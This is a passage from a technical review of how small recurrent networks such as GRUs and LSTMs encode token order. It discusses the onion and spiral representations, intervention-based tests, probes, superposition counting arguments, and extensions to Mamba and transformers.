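Momeni and colleagues also looked for the same geometry in recordings from the human auditory cortex. Twenty patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring listened to 152 short sentences, and 59 electrodes in 9 of the patients responded to the speech. The researchers measured how much activity across these electrodes changed from one phoneme to the next. The change was smaller later in the word, with a Spearman correlation of −0.38 between its size and the phoneme's position, over 1,110 phonemes. Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds produce weaker responses, but the decline also appeared among phonemes of similar predictability, except for a rise at position 4 among the least predictable. The patients only listened, so the recordings don't establish that the brain uses magnitude to recover the order of phonemes. The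 researchers also couldn't test for rotation, which would require many repetitions of the same phonemes at several positions.

Other human data suggest that direction depends less on position in the brain than in the LSTM. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 21 people listening to stories. They trained a decoder to recognise the features of phonemes at the start of a word, and it also worked for later phonemes. It explained at most 71% of the explainable variance at the first position and between 23% and 37% at the others. Gwilliams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the drop reflects an additional code for position or other differences between the phonemes. The brain's pattern for each phoneme did change with the time since the phoneme began,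 which could also preserve order without encoding the phoneme's place in the word.

Recordings from monkeys show a code closer to a spiral. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022), two monkeys memorised sequences of two or three locations on a screen. Each position in the sequence had its own two-dimensional subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. The locations formed a ring in each subspace, and in the clearest data the ring was smaller for later positions. Subspaces for neighbouring positions overlapped more than those for distant ones, much as in the LSTM. But even neighbours overlapped only slightly, so the code is more like a set of slots of decreasing size than a shared direction that turns gradually.

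### Primacy gradients in memory psychology

The primacy gradients that psychologists use to explain list recall differ somewhat from an onion. In the primacy model, as *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes it, each item has one unit less activation than the one before, and random noise affects which item is most active. The magnitudes in an onion instead fall by a roughly constant ratio.

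A typical error in human recall supports the idea of a gradient. If people hear A, B, C and wrongly recall B first, they are about twice as likely to recall A next as to recall C. A gradient predicts this because A is still the most active item. Peeling would often produce the same error.

A gradient can't explain why people sometimes mistakenly recall an item from the same position in the previous list, because it stores which items come earlier but doesn't attach any item to a position. In *Serial Recall*, a review of this research, Hurlstone concludes that people combine a primacy gradient with position marking, in which each item is linked to a signal that changes gradually through the list. Some models generate that signal from oscillators running at different frequencies. Momeni and colleagues compare their rotation to these models, and the comparison fits the formula well because each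 pair of entries in the scale turns at its own speed.

They also use the spiral to explain why the LSTM makes more errors in the middle of a word than at either end. The first phoneme has the largest magnitude, which protects it, and the last has no later phonemes to disturb it. People show a similar pattern when they recall lists. The evidence from the original network is thin because that network got only 11 of the 400 pseudowords wrong, but Dager and colleagues report consistent results from ten more networks trained with the same settings. The explanation also leaves out how the decoder retrieves the phonemes. If it peels them off in order, errors in the early subtractions would affect the last phoneme most. Momeni and colleagues edited the stored state but did not test whether the decoder reads it by peeling.

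### One network, one size, one language

Momeni and colleagues studied a single trained network and state that they have not shown the same code in other sizes or architectures. Their network differs from the small GRUs in having two state vectors, separate weights for reading and writing, and a vocabulary of English phonemes instead of random tokens. Any of these differences could explain why its directions turn. They did not fit the spiral edit to a GRU, so the small GRUs might also use some rotation that the onion edit misses.

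Network size could also matter. Among the GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained, those with 128 units differ from the smallest ones, since swaps of paired tokens succeed 54% of the time. Momeni and colleagues suggest measuring whether the angle between neighbouring positions grows towards 90 degrees as networks get larger. If it does, the onion format would gradually turn into separate subspaces through rotation, with small networks rotating each token only slightly and large ones giving each position its own directions.

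## Whether a successful edit shows how the network stores the sequence

Csordás and colleagues fitted the onion edit to change the GRU's output. A high score could therefore mean that the GRU stores tokens by magnitude, or only that the formula is flexible enough to move the state to one that gives the right output. The same doubt applies to the spiral edit, which Momeni and colleagues trained the same way.

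### The edit on large networks

The edit also works on networks that store tokens in slots. Csordás and colleagues report scores of 0.91 at 256 units, 0.95 at 512 and 0.94 at 1024, all higher than in the small networks that the edit was meant to explain. But in these larger networks, swaps of paired tokens succeed at least 97% of the time, so separate subspaces already account for how they store the sequence. A high score on the edit is therefore not enough to identify an onion representation.

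Csordás and colleagues call this result surprising and suggest an explanation. In the large networks, too, the gates start open, then close in order as the sequence goes on. No single channel of the edit can match a gate that closes sharply, but each channel has its own decay rate, and a mixture of these rates can approximate one.

An idealised network with nine slots shows how this could work. The channels of the fifth slot need a scale of 1 at position 5 and 0 everywhere else. The edit's formula adds an exponential to a straight line, so its curve bends only one way if γ is positive. If the curve is 0 at positions 1 and 9 and 1 at position 5, it must be at least 0.75 at position 4. In a single channel, an edit to the fourth token would therefore also disturb the fifth slot.

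The GRU reads its state through weighted sums of many channels, and these sums can follow more patterns across positions than a single decaying channel can. For example, subtracting a channel that decays by 0.4 per position from one that decays by 0.8 gives 0.40, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.38 at the first four positions, which peaks at the second. In principle, nine channels with different decay rates can produce any pattern over nine positions, given the right weights. A 1024-unit network has over 100 channels per slot, while a 64-unit network has about seven, and the network must distinguish 30 tokens in each slot. The edit should therefore be much better at imitating slots in a large network than in a small one.

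According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions. The large networks are an example of this. In the 1024-unit GRU, slot swaps and onion edits both succeed, though the gates' behaviour fits slots better.

### The edit on networks without output feedback

The best evidence that the edit can fail comes from GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained without output feedback. At every output step, these networks receive a padding token instead of the token they just produced.

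| Accuracy of the onion edit | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with output feedback | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Networks without it | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The most useful comparison is between 64-unit networks with and without feedback. Both repeat at least 97% of sequences correctly, and the edit has the same formula and number of adjustable values in each, but it succeeds 87% of the time with feedback and 41% without it. The edit's flexibility alone is therefore not enough to produce the 87% success rate at this size. The difference at 48 units is harder to interpret because networks that small don't learn the task well without feedback.

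The two kinds of network also have different decoders, and one might tolerate an imprecise edit better than the other. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since a decoder that peels off tokens should be especially sensitive to small errors.

The larger networks without feedback support the idea that the edit can imitate slots. Single-token swaps work almost perfectly in those with 128 or more units, so they all have slots. Yet the edit's accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.98 as the number of channels grows. A high score is therefore good evidence for an onion in a 64-unit network but poor evidence in a 1024-unit one.

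### Evidence from the gates and probes

The gates of the 64-unit network provide separate evidence, because no one fitted them to the onion hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues designed the edit after noticing that the gates closed gradually and together.

The onion probe's success is weaker evidence for an onion representation than it seems, because the probe also reads 96% of sequences correctly from 64-unit networks without feedback, where the onion edit usually fails. This is possibly because the probe's classifier has a hidden layer, and each subtraction can change the state in a way that marks how many tokens the probe has read. The classifier could then use that mark to read one slot after another.

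The probes that don't peel separate the two kinds of network much better than the onion probe does. At 64 units, the multilayer probe scores 0.95 on networks without feedback and 0.04 on networks with it. So the evidence for an onion representation is that the onion probe succeeds and the multilayer probe fails on the same network.

### The shape of the scale

Even if position changes a token's magnitude, the magnitude need not fall exponentially. Momeni and colleagues tested this in their word-repeating LSTM by fitting ten scale functions to edits that turn a real word into a pseudoword. The table shows eight of these functions.

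| Scale | All pseudowords | Only pseudowords with familiar sound patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One curve shared by all channels | 0.635 | 0.768 |
| Onion (exponential plus a line) | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| Pure decay | 0.651 | 0.807 |
| Straight line | 0.658 | 0.794 |
| Mixtures of two shared curves | 0.723 | 0.865 |
| Spiral | 0.729 | 0.866 |
| Separate vector for each position | 0.773 | 0.878 |
| Mixtures of eight shared curves | 0.780 | 0.898 |

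A straight line does as well as the onion formula. The line is a special case of that formula, with the exponential term set to zero, so its small lead on all pseudowords must come from training and not from a better description of the network. With familiar sound patterns, the onion formula leads instead. These results come from single runs and give no reason to prefer an exponential to a line in this LSTM.

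The first row is the purest version of the magnitude account. Momeni and colleagues freely fitted one strength for each position, shared by all channels, so the edit for a given pair of phonemes always lies along the same line. Giving each channel its own onion curve raises accuracy by only 0.015. But it's unclear how much of the 0.635 depends on magnitude, because there is no version with the same scale at every position to compare it with.

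Adding a second shared curve raises accuracy to 0.723 because it lets the edit's direction change with position. This is almost as accurate as the spiral, has fewer numbers to fit, and does not assume that the direction turns steadily. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that the direction changes than that it follows the spiral's formula. A separate vector for each position does better still, so none of the smooth formulas captures everything that an edit of this kind can use.

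The exponential has more support in the GRUs, because the edit scored only 21% in the control that set each channel's scale to j plus a constant. The learned token vectors can absorb any overall factor, so this control effectively makes the scale a straight line whose slope can differ between channels.

Sequence length may explain why a line fails in the GRU but works in the LSTM. Most words have only a few phonemes, and a line can approximate an exponential over a short range. Nine random tokens require a much larger range of magnitudes, and a line that reached a very small value at the end would fall far too slowly at the start.

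The control may also have failed partly because training had to move the constant to about −10 for the magnitude to fall over nine positions, and that may be far from its starting value. Csordás and colleagues didn't fit a separate vector for each position, so there is no upper bound for judging the exponential in the GRUs.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an intervention can always succeed if the method behind it is flexible enough. They studied interchange interventions that use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the hidden state to new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues allowed any invertible function and proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network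 that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as token sequences are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every variable in the algorithm its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

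To construct the map, the proof first assigns new coordinates to every state that a real input can produce. It chooses them so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state, which is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable in the algorithm.

The second step deals with the swaps, which exchange coordinates between two runs and create combinations that no input produces. Because no input produces them, the map can be defined to convert each combination back to an unused hidden state from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires, so the map in effect contains a table of the right answers.

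The small GRUs nearly meet these assumptions. The number of sequences is finite, nine positions need only nine channels plus a spare, and the networks repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. If the hidden state had unlimited precision, some non-linear map could therefore swap single tokens in the 48-unit network, where rotations fail completely. Success with such a map would not be evidence that the network has slots.

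Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of this kind, using reversible neural networks. In one task, the answer is "true" if the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. On small networks with random weights, the interventions succeeded over 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In language models, the task was to name the recipient in a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to", after an introduction that names Juana and Kristi. The interventions worked perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

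Geiger, who also worked on the onion result, replied to the theorem with Harding and Icard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept that an unrestricted map can establish implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives control over the network. But they argue that such an implementation needn't explain much, since a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs.

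One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When they tested the maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, the interventions failed on a language model with random weights but still worked perfectly on the trained model. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

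### How far the theorem applies to the onion edit

The onion edit is much more restricted than the maps in the theorem, which can treat every altered state separately. The edit depends only on the position, the old token and the new one, so to change d to c in second place, it adds the same vector to the state of every sequence that has d there. At 64 units it has only 2,176 adjustable numbers, too few to store a separate answer for each sequence. It also fails on networks without feedback, which confirms that it can't fit every network.

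The theorem is more relevant to the feature space that Csordás and colleagues built from the onion probe, because the probe is non-linear. But an interchange in that space reduces to an onion edit whenever the probe decodes both sequences correctly, so the restrictions on onion edits still apply.

Restricting a method to linear maps avoids the theorem, but false successes are still possible. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a rotation combined with another linear map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The onion edit could be a similar false success if its vectors changed the output by a route the GRU doesn't normally use.

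### Tests that would discriminate better

Researchers could fit the scale on some positions and test it on others. If a scale is 1 at the first position and 0.4 at the second, a straight line gives −0.2 at the third, while an exponential that decays to zero gives 0.16. The onion formula has four parameters per channel, so researchers would need to fit it on at least five positions to test the curve itself. Separate vectors for each position can't be used to predict the scale at other positions, however well they fit. Momeni and colleagues point out that their formulas predict the scale at unfitted positions, but they don't report how accurate the predictions are.

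Researchers could also leave out particular combinations of token and position, for example by training the edit to add and remove c at other positions but never at position 2. In an onion, c has the same vector everywhere, so the edit should still be able to write it at position 2. In a network whose slots occupy separate channels, the edit should fail, because training at other positions provides no information about how the second slot stores c. This test would distinguish the small networks from the 1024-unit one, which the existing scores don't do.

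A more direct check would compare the edited state with the state the GRU produces when it reads the target sequence. The two match exactly in the hand-built onion model, but they may not in a trained network. A large difference could mean that the edit works through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that common interventions often produce states outside the network's normal range. Some of these differences don't affect behavior, while others activate pathways that are normally inactive. A mismatch would therefore need further study before it could be treated as evidence against the edit.

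An even better test would leave the output out of the fitting. Researchers could run the GRU on pairs of sequences that differ in one token, fit the scales and token vectors to the differences between the final states, and only then test whether the edit changes the output correctly. They could also compare the fitted scales with the weight that the gates give each token's candidate state in the final state. If the small GRUs store position by magnitude, the scales should fall from one position to the next at roughly the same rate as those weights.

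## How hidden-state size and output feedback change the encoding

Csordás and colleagues trained the same architecture at six sizes, and the way it stores sequences changes gradually with size. The table gives the accuracy at each size of subspace swaps and of a linear probe that decodes the whole sequence from the final state.

| Networks with output feedback | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1024 |
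|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token swaps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Pair swaps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The change is probably even more gradual than it appears in the first row. A single-token swap replaces about half the positions at once and counts as a success only if every output token is right. If errors are independent, a score of 0.18 on sequences of four to nine tokens means that about three in four tokens are correct. A swap that changed nothing would still get about half of them right, because the unselected positions already match the target. By this rough measure, the 256-unit networks are about halfway to having a separate, exchangeable slot for each position.

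### The middle sizes

At 256 units, pair swaps succeed 97% of the time and single-token swaps only 18%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that medium-sized networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens, but gates that close a little too slowly could produce the same scores. Suppose a channel's update gate is 1 at the first token, 0.5 at the second and 0 from then on. The channel ends up with half of each token's candidate, so moving it to another state changes both tokens and a single-token swap fails. A pair swap still works because the base and the source have the same neighbours around the tested token, so moving the blended channel changes only that token.

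So the pair test can succeed even if the network never compares its input with stored pairs. The linear probe's score of 0.89 fits this explanation, since a weighted sum can separate two blended tokens if different channels mix them in different proportions. But a linear probe might also decode single tokens from true pair slots. Plots of the gates at 256 units would help settle the question, but Csordás and colleagues plot them only for networks of 64 and 1024 units.

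The 128-unit networks are the hardest to classify. The paper's introduction lists them among those with a separate subspace for each position, but single-token swaps succeed only 1% of the time. Pair swaps succeed 54% of the time, and the onion edit succeeds much more often. The pair-swap scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05 across the five runs, so each network must be somewhere between having pair slots and lacking them, rather than the five being a mixture of both kinds.

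That leaves at least two possibilities. Some positions might have their own subspaces while the others share directions, or all the subspaces might overlap enough to make about half the swaps fail. Scores for each position would help distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only averages.

### Counting directions

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion format in small networks by the number of directions each encoding needs. A network that stores each position separately needs one direction for each token at each position, or 30 × 9 = 270 directions. (They write 300, which would be correct for ten positions.) A 64-dimensional state has at most 64 directions at right angles to each other. If magnitude marks position, the network needs only 30 directions, one per token.

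This argument is weaker than it looks, because directions don't have to be at right angles. Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They treat the main question as whether a decoder can recover the features despite the overlap. This depends partly on how many features are active at once, and in the repeat task at most nine of the 270 are.

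Nine separate slots fit into 48 channels if each slot uses five. Within five channels, there are 40 vectors of length 1 with exactly two non-zero entries, each either $1/\sqrt2$ or $-1/\sqrt2$, because there are ten ways to choose the two channels and four ways to choose the signs. The cosine between any two of these vectors is at most 0.5. If 30 of them represent the 30 tokens, a weighted sum for each token, with that token's vector as the weights, gives the stored token a score of 1 and every other token a score of at most 0.5. Nine slots take 45 channels and leave three for other information, such as the length of the sequence.

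The number of directions therefore doesn't rule out slots in a small network. Slots may still be harder to use there, since the margins between tokens are smaller than in a large network. The network also needs some capacity to retrieve the slots in order, which a count of stored directions doesn't include.

### Networks without output feedback

Csordás and colleagues tested whether size alone determines the format by changing how the network produces its output. They used the same six sizes with the networks that receive only padding during output.

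| Networks without output feedback | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token swaps | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pair swaps | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 64 units, networks without output feedback repeat sequences with an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for networks with feedback. A linear probe decodes 89% of sequences from the hidden states of networks without feedback, but only 1% from those with it. So 64 dimensions are enough for a network to store sequences in a linearly readable code.

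The results are also evidence against 270 as a minimum number of dimensions, because single-token swaps work perfectly at 128 units without feedback. With feedback, they become reliable only at 512 units, the first size tested above 270, which on its own might seem to support the counting argument.

With output feedback, the linear code appears at larger network sizes. The linear probe scores 0.31 on networks without feedback at 48 hidden units and 0.89 at 64, and it reaches the same scores on networks with feedback at 128 and 256 units. Networks with feedback therefore need roughly three to four times as many units for the probe to read them equally well.

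Csordás and colleagues say that the 64-unit networks without feedback store pairs. This would be odd, because a network that receives only padding has no current token to compare with the first member of each pair. They also note that removing feedback takes away some of the advantages of storing pairs. These networks seem more likely to store single tokens blended with their neighbours, as in the example of the slowly closing gate.

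The 48-unit networks without feedback do worse on the task, and no edit works well on them. An appendix to the paper states that pair swaps succeed at every size in networks without feedback, but the table there lists 0.18 at 48 units. The control therefore doesn't show that the swap method can find subspaces at 48 units, so the case against slots in the 48-unit networks with feedback must depend more on other evidence, such as the probes.

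Networks with 48 units perform poorly, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of distinguishing so many directions in so few dimensions. The networks' final states still contain most of the information, since a new GRU decoder with feedback recovers 92% of sequences correctly from them. A new GRU decoder without feedback recovers 77%, so much of the difficulty seems to be in decoding the states without feedback. The networks also differ from run to run, and a probe with one hidden layer averages 0.53 on them, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

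### How size and feedback interact

In these experiments, the onion format appears only when a network is small and also receives its own output. The 64-unit networks without feedback have a linearly readable code instead, and the 1024-unit networks with feedback have slots.

Both conditions make sense if the network learns to store the sequence in a way that suits its decoder. Feedback makes peeling practical by identifying the token to subtract. Peeling offers little advantage in a large network, where slots are easy to build and read. In a small network, slots have narrower margins and leave few channels for stepping through them, and peeling avoids both problems.

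This explains what training tends to produce, rather than what a network of a given size can do. The 64-unit networks without feedback were slightly more accurate, which suggests that the onion isn't the most accurate code available at that size. However, a network with feedback can't use their solution unchanged, because it reads and writes with the same weights, and a token that enters the state strongly during reading has to have a different effect during output. Csordás and colleagues don't report how the code develops during training, so it's unclear whether small networks develop slots first.

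Besides changing the information about the last token, padding also marks every output step as an output step. With feedback, a "b" during output is the same input as a "b" during reading, so the network has to store which phase it is in. This may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of network. Researchers could test this by feeding each produced token back through a second set of input vectors used only during output. The LSTM that Momeni and colleagues studied has separate weights for the two phases and still stores later phonemes at smaller magnitudes, so some coding by magnitude is probably possible without shared weights.

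Another useful experiment would change the task but not the network. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the encoding depends on hidden-state size relative to the task, but they used 30 symbols and a maximum length of nine throughout. If they are right, small networks should use slots when sequences are short enough. A 64-unit network trained on sequences of at most two tokens would have 32 channels per position, slightly more than a 256-unit network has with nine positions. Pair swaps would not be informative, since a two-token sequence contains only one pair, but the linear probe should score high.

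### Storing features and their ages

*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of recurrent memory that counts what a network has to store in much the same way. The paper studies networks that reproduce each input after a fixed delay of k steps. At any moment, such a network has to hold the last k + 1 inputs and keep track of how old each one is. With d features, that makes d(k + 1) combinations of feature and age, as Shi and colleagues point out. For 30 features and a delay of eight steps, the total is again 270.

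In the simplest version, the update is linear, and the hidden state is

$$
h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^{\,s}\, W_x\, x_{t-s}
$$

The matrix $W_x$ writes the input into the state, and $W_h$ acts on the state at every step, so an input that is $s$ steps old has passed through $W_h$ $s$ times. The same feature can therefore have a different direction at each age. The network reads its output along one fixed direction, which should match the feature's direction at the age when the input is due.

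Sharma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference that cause errors. In projection interference, an input from the wrong time step lies partly along the readout direction and so affects the output. In composition interference, two inputs add up to a state that looks like a third input that never occurred. They derive the expected error of a linear network as a sum of four terms, two of which measure these kinds of interference.

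A linear readout can't solve the delay task if inputs differ only in magnitude, because reading out one input also picks up the others (projection interference). Suppose the state is a single number, $x_t + 0.4\,x_{t-1} + 0.16\,x_{t-2}$, and the network has to output $x_{t-2}$. Multiplying the state by 6.25 gives $x_{t-2}$ the right weight, but it also adds 6.25 times the newest input. The network therefore has to store inputs of different ages in different directions. In trained linear networks with two units, each input's contribution to the state rotates and shrinks at every step, so it spirals towards the origin. The newest inputs are the largest in these networks, while the oldest are the largest in an onion state.

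The arrangement changes when the readout has a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. An input stored on the side opposite the readout direction then produces no output while it waits. When inputs are rare, networks with a linear update use this half of the space, and the directions from the newest input to the one due for output span about 270 degrees. When inputs are frequent, the directions span only about 90 degrees, probably because inputs on the negative side would often cancel the output that is due. Networks that also have a ReLU in the update can store all the waiting inputs in the half that produces no output and erase each input as soon as they have output it.

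Two-unit networks trained on five features of unequal importance drop whole features when they run out of room. They keep all five with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at a delay of two, and only one at longer delays. Keeping a feature for part of the delay is useless, because the network has to output it at the end. The small GRUs can't be saving much space this way, because all 30 symbols are equally common in the repeat task. Dropping one symbol would cause errors in about a fifth of sequences of four to nine tokens, and even the 48-unit networks with feedback get only about 5% wrong. They need some other way to save space, and with feedback they can use magnitude.

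The theory fits the GRUs without feedback better than it fits the onion representation. It assumes that features are directions, and none of its networks receives its own output, so they can't use peeling. Its networks also have no gates, and much of the analysis concerns states with two units, although Sharma and colleagues trained some with up to 100. According to Shi and colleagues, only about 8% to 54% of the trained models in the reported experiments had the arrangements the theory describes.

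In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) approach the same limit by asking how small changes to each input affect the final state. They collect these effects in a matrix with one row per hidden unit. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can move the state, and it can't exceed the number of units. In practice, the effective number of directions was often much lower. They measured it by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

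A large state therefore doesn't guarantee a good memory. In one experiment by Dobson and Ragni, networks had to output ten tokens after a gap of 100 or 250 blank steps. The networks had eight units per step of the sequence, or 960 and 2,160 units in total. A standard recurrent network failed at both gaps. A network whose update preserves the magnitude of the state also failed at both, apart from a brief near-success at the shorter one. A network with a fixed update that shifts each input into the next block of units solved both.

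The onion is an interesting case for this analysis because its rank need not grow with the sequence. In an idealised onion, every position writes through the same matrix V, scaled by $s_j$. The matrix of effects is then

$$
J = [\,s_1 V,\; s_2 V,\; \dots,\; s_L V\,], \qquad JJ^{\top} = \Big(\sum_j s_j^2\Big)\, VV^{\top}
$$

The sum only rescales $VV^{\top}$, so the stable rank is the same for nine tokens as for one, whereas nine separate slots of equal strength would make it nine times as large. One could therefore test for onions without fitting an edit, by measuring how a GRU's stable rank grows as it reads. An onion can store nine tokens despite its constant stable rank, because they come from a list of 30 and the network can remove them one by one. Dobson and Ragni studied only networks without gates and left the effect of gating to future work.

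### LSTMs, state-space models and transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspect that other gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, also benefit from onion representations, but they tested only GRUs. The best evidence for LSTMs is the word-repeating network, where magnitude falls with position but direction also changes. Lei and colleagues found that recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, instead kept objects in subspaces that depended on how long ago each object appeared.

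State-space models have a mechanism that could produce falling magnitudes. In Mamba, a widely used model of this kind, the update given in *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) is

$$
h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t
$$

The number $\Delta_t$ works much like a GRU's update gate. A high value nearly erases the old state and writes the new input strongly, while a low value preserves the old state. If A is −1 and B is constant, successive $\Delta_t$ values of 1, 0.297 and 0.107 store three tokens with weights of 0.668, 0.267 and 0.107, each about 0.4 times the one before. This is close to the gate schedule for an onion in a GRU.

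Each Mamba block computes $\Delta_t$ only from its current input, so the first block has little information about how far the sequence has progressed. Later blocks could get that information from earlier ones. A deep Mamba model could therefore write tokens at decreasing magnitudes, but the equations don't make it likely that training would produce this encoding.

Existing studies of Mamba address other questions about its memory. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), small models learned to return the value that had followed a given key earlier in the input. They compared the current token with stored keys, much as a GRU with pair slots would to find its next token. But because the task is to look up pairs, it shows little about how the same model would store a random sequence.

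*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) examines what a larger model, Mamba-2, retains as it processes a prompt. After the words "Space Needle", a readout of one layer's recurrent state ranked "Seattle" first through the end of the prompt, although the prompt never named the city. Unlike the later tokens in an onion representation, this information could be read without first removing anything else. However, the model may store a single fact differently from an ordered list.

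Reconstructing a text from the final state wouldn't show the state's format either, because among the GRUs, a decoder with feedback reads slots and onions about equally well. A successful reconstruction is evidence only of what the state contains. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains a second Mamba model to do this reconstruction, to find out what kinds of words the first one forgets.

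Csordás and colleagues conjecture that the pressure to compress might lead to onion-like codes even in very large transformers, because language models have to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. They did not test this, and their control weakens the argument, because 64-unit GRUs without feedback had to compress the same sequences into the same number of dimensions and learned a linearly readable code. A model can also save space by giving features overlapping directions, which works well when few features are active at once.

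A transformer receives its own output as input, which is one of the two conditions under which the GRUs learned onion representations. But it can also attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to store an ordered list in a single vector. If onion-like codes occur in transformers, they may be more likely where a model has to store several items in one position's residual stream and later layers can remove them one at a time.

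## Whether the onion representation is non-linear

Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, treat it as one case of a broader format, in which a state is a sum of vectors that each encode a token and its position. The two groups agree on how the small GRUs store a sequence but disagree about which property makes a code linear. The disagreement matters in practice because probes, steering vectors and subspace swaps rely on different properties.

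A decimal number works much like an onion representation. The number 347 is 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 7, so a digit's place sets its scale, and to get the number from its digits one only has to multiply each digit by a fixed factor and add the results. Recovering the digits is harder, because to find the 4, one first has to identify the 3 and subtract 300.

### The case for calling it non-linear

Csordás and colleagues call a code linear if each position has its own subspace. An onion representation is non-linear in this sense because all positions share the same directions, and "any direction will cross-cut multiple layers". In "b d d c", for instance, the second and third tokens add up to 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56 along the direction of d, and no part of that direction belongs to the second position alone.

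Sequences of two tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose the scales are 1 and 0.4, and each token is either b or d. The amounts of b and d always add up to 1.4, so only the difference between them varies.

| Sequence | d d | d b | b d | b b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of d minus amount of b | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| First token | d | d | b | b |
| Second token | d | b | d | b |

A threshold at zero identifies the first token. The second token alternates from left to right, so no single threshold or other linear classifier can identify it.

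Geiger and colleagues call onion representations "patently non-linear". Their theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm makes this precise. One re-describes the network's state with an invertible function, then groups the new coordinates into the algorithm's variables. If the function must be linear, a pure onion has no separate variable for each position, for the same reason that subspace swaps fail. If it can be non-linear, the function that Csordás and colleagues built from their onion probe supplies such variables, except where the probe makes errors. In a footnote, Geiger and colleagues also describe the state as a sum of vectors, so they don't dispute that part of the opposing case. They add that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

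Lee and colleagues' September 2026 survey counts the onion representation as evidence against the strong hypothesis and names the feature as "token position". That label is a little misleading, because the feature that lacks a linear code is the identity of the token at each position. The difference matters because the survey itself argues that a claim about linearity is well defined only for a particular model, place in that model, definition of the feature and dataset.

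### Binding tokens to positions

Zhang and McCoy write the linear representation hypothesis as a sum with one vector per concept. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) uses nearly the same definition but weights each vector. If the concepts are just the tokens, a sum can't store their order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which would have the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

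Role-filler binding, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solves it by taking the tensor product of each token's vector (the filler) and its position's vector (the role) before adding, as in the sums that described the digit-copying GRUs. Let b be (1, 0) and d be (0, 1), and let the roles for the two positions be $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (1, 1)$. The sequence "b d" then becomes

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}
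+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

while "d b" becomes

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}
+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}
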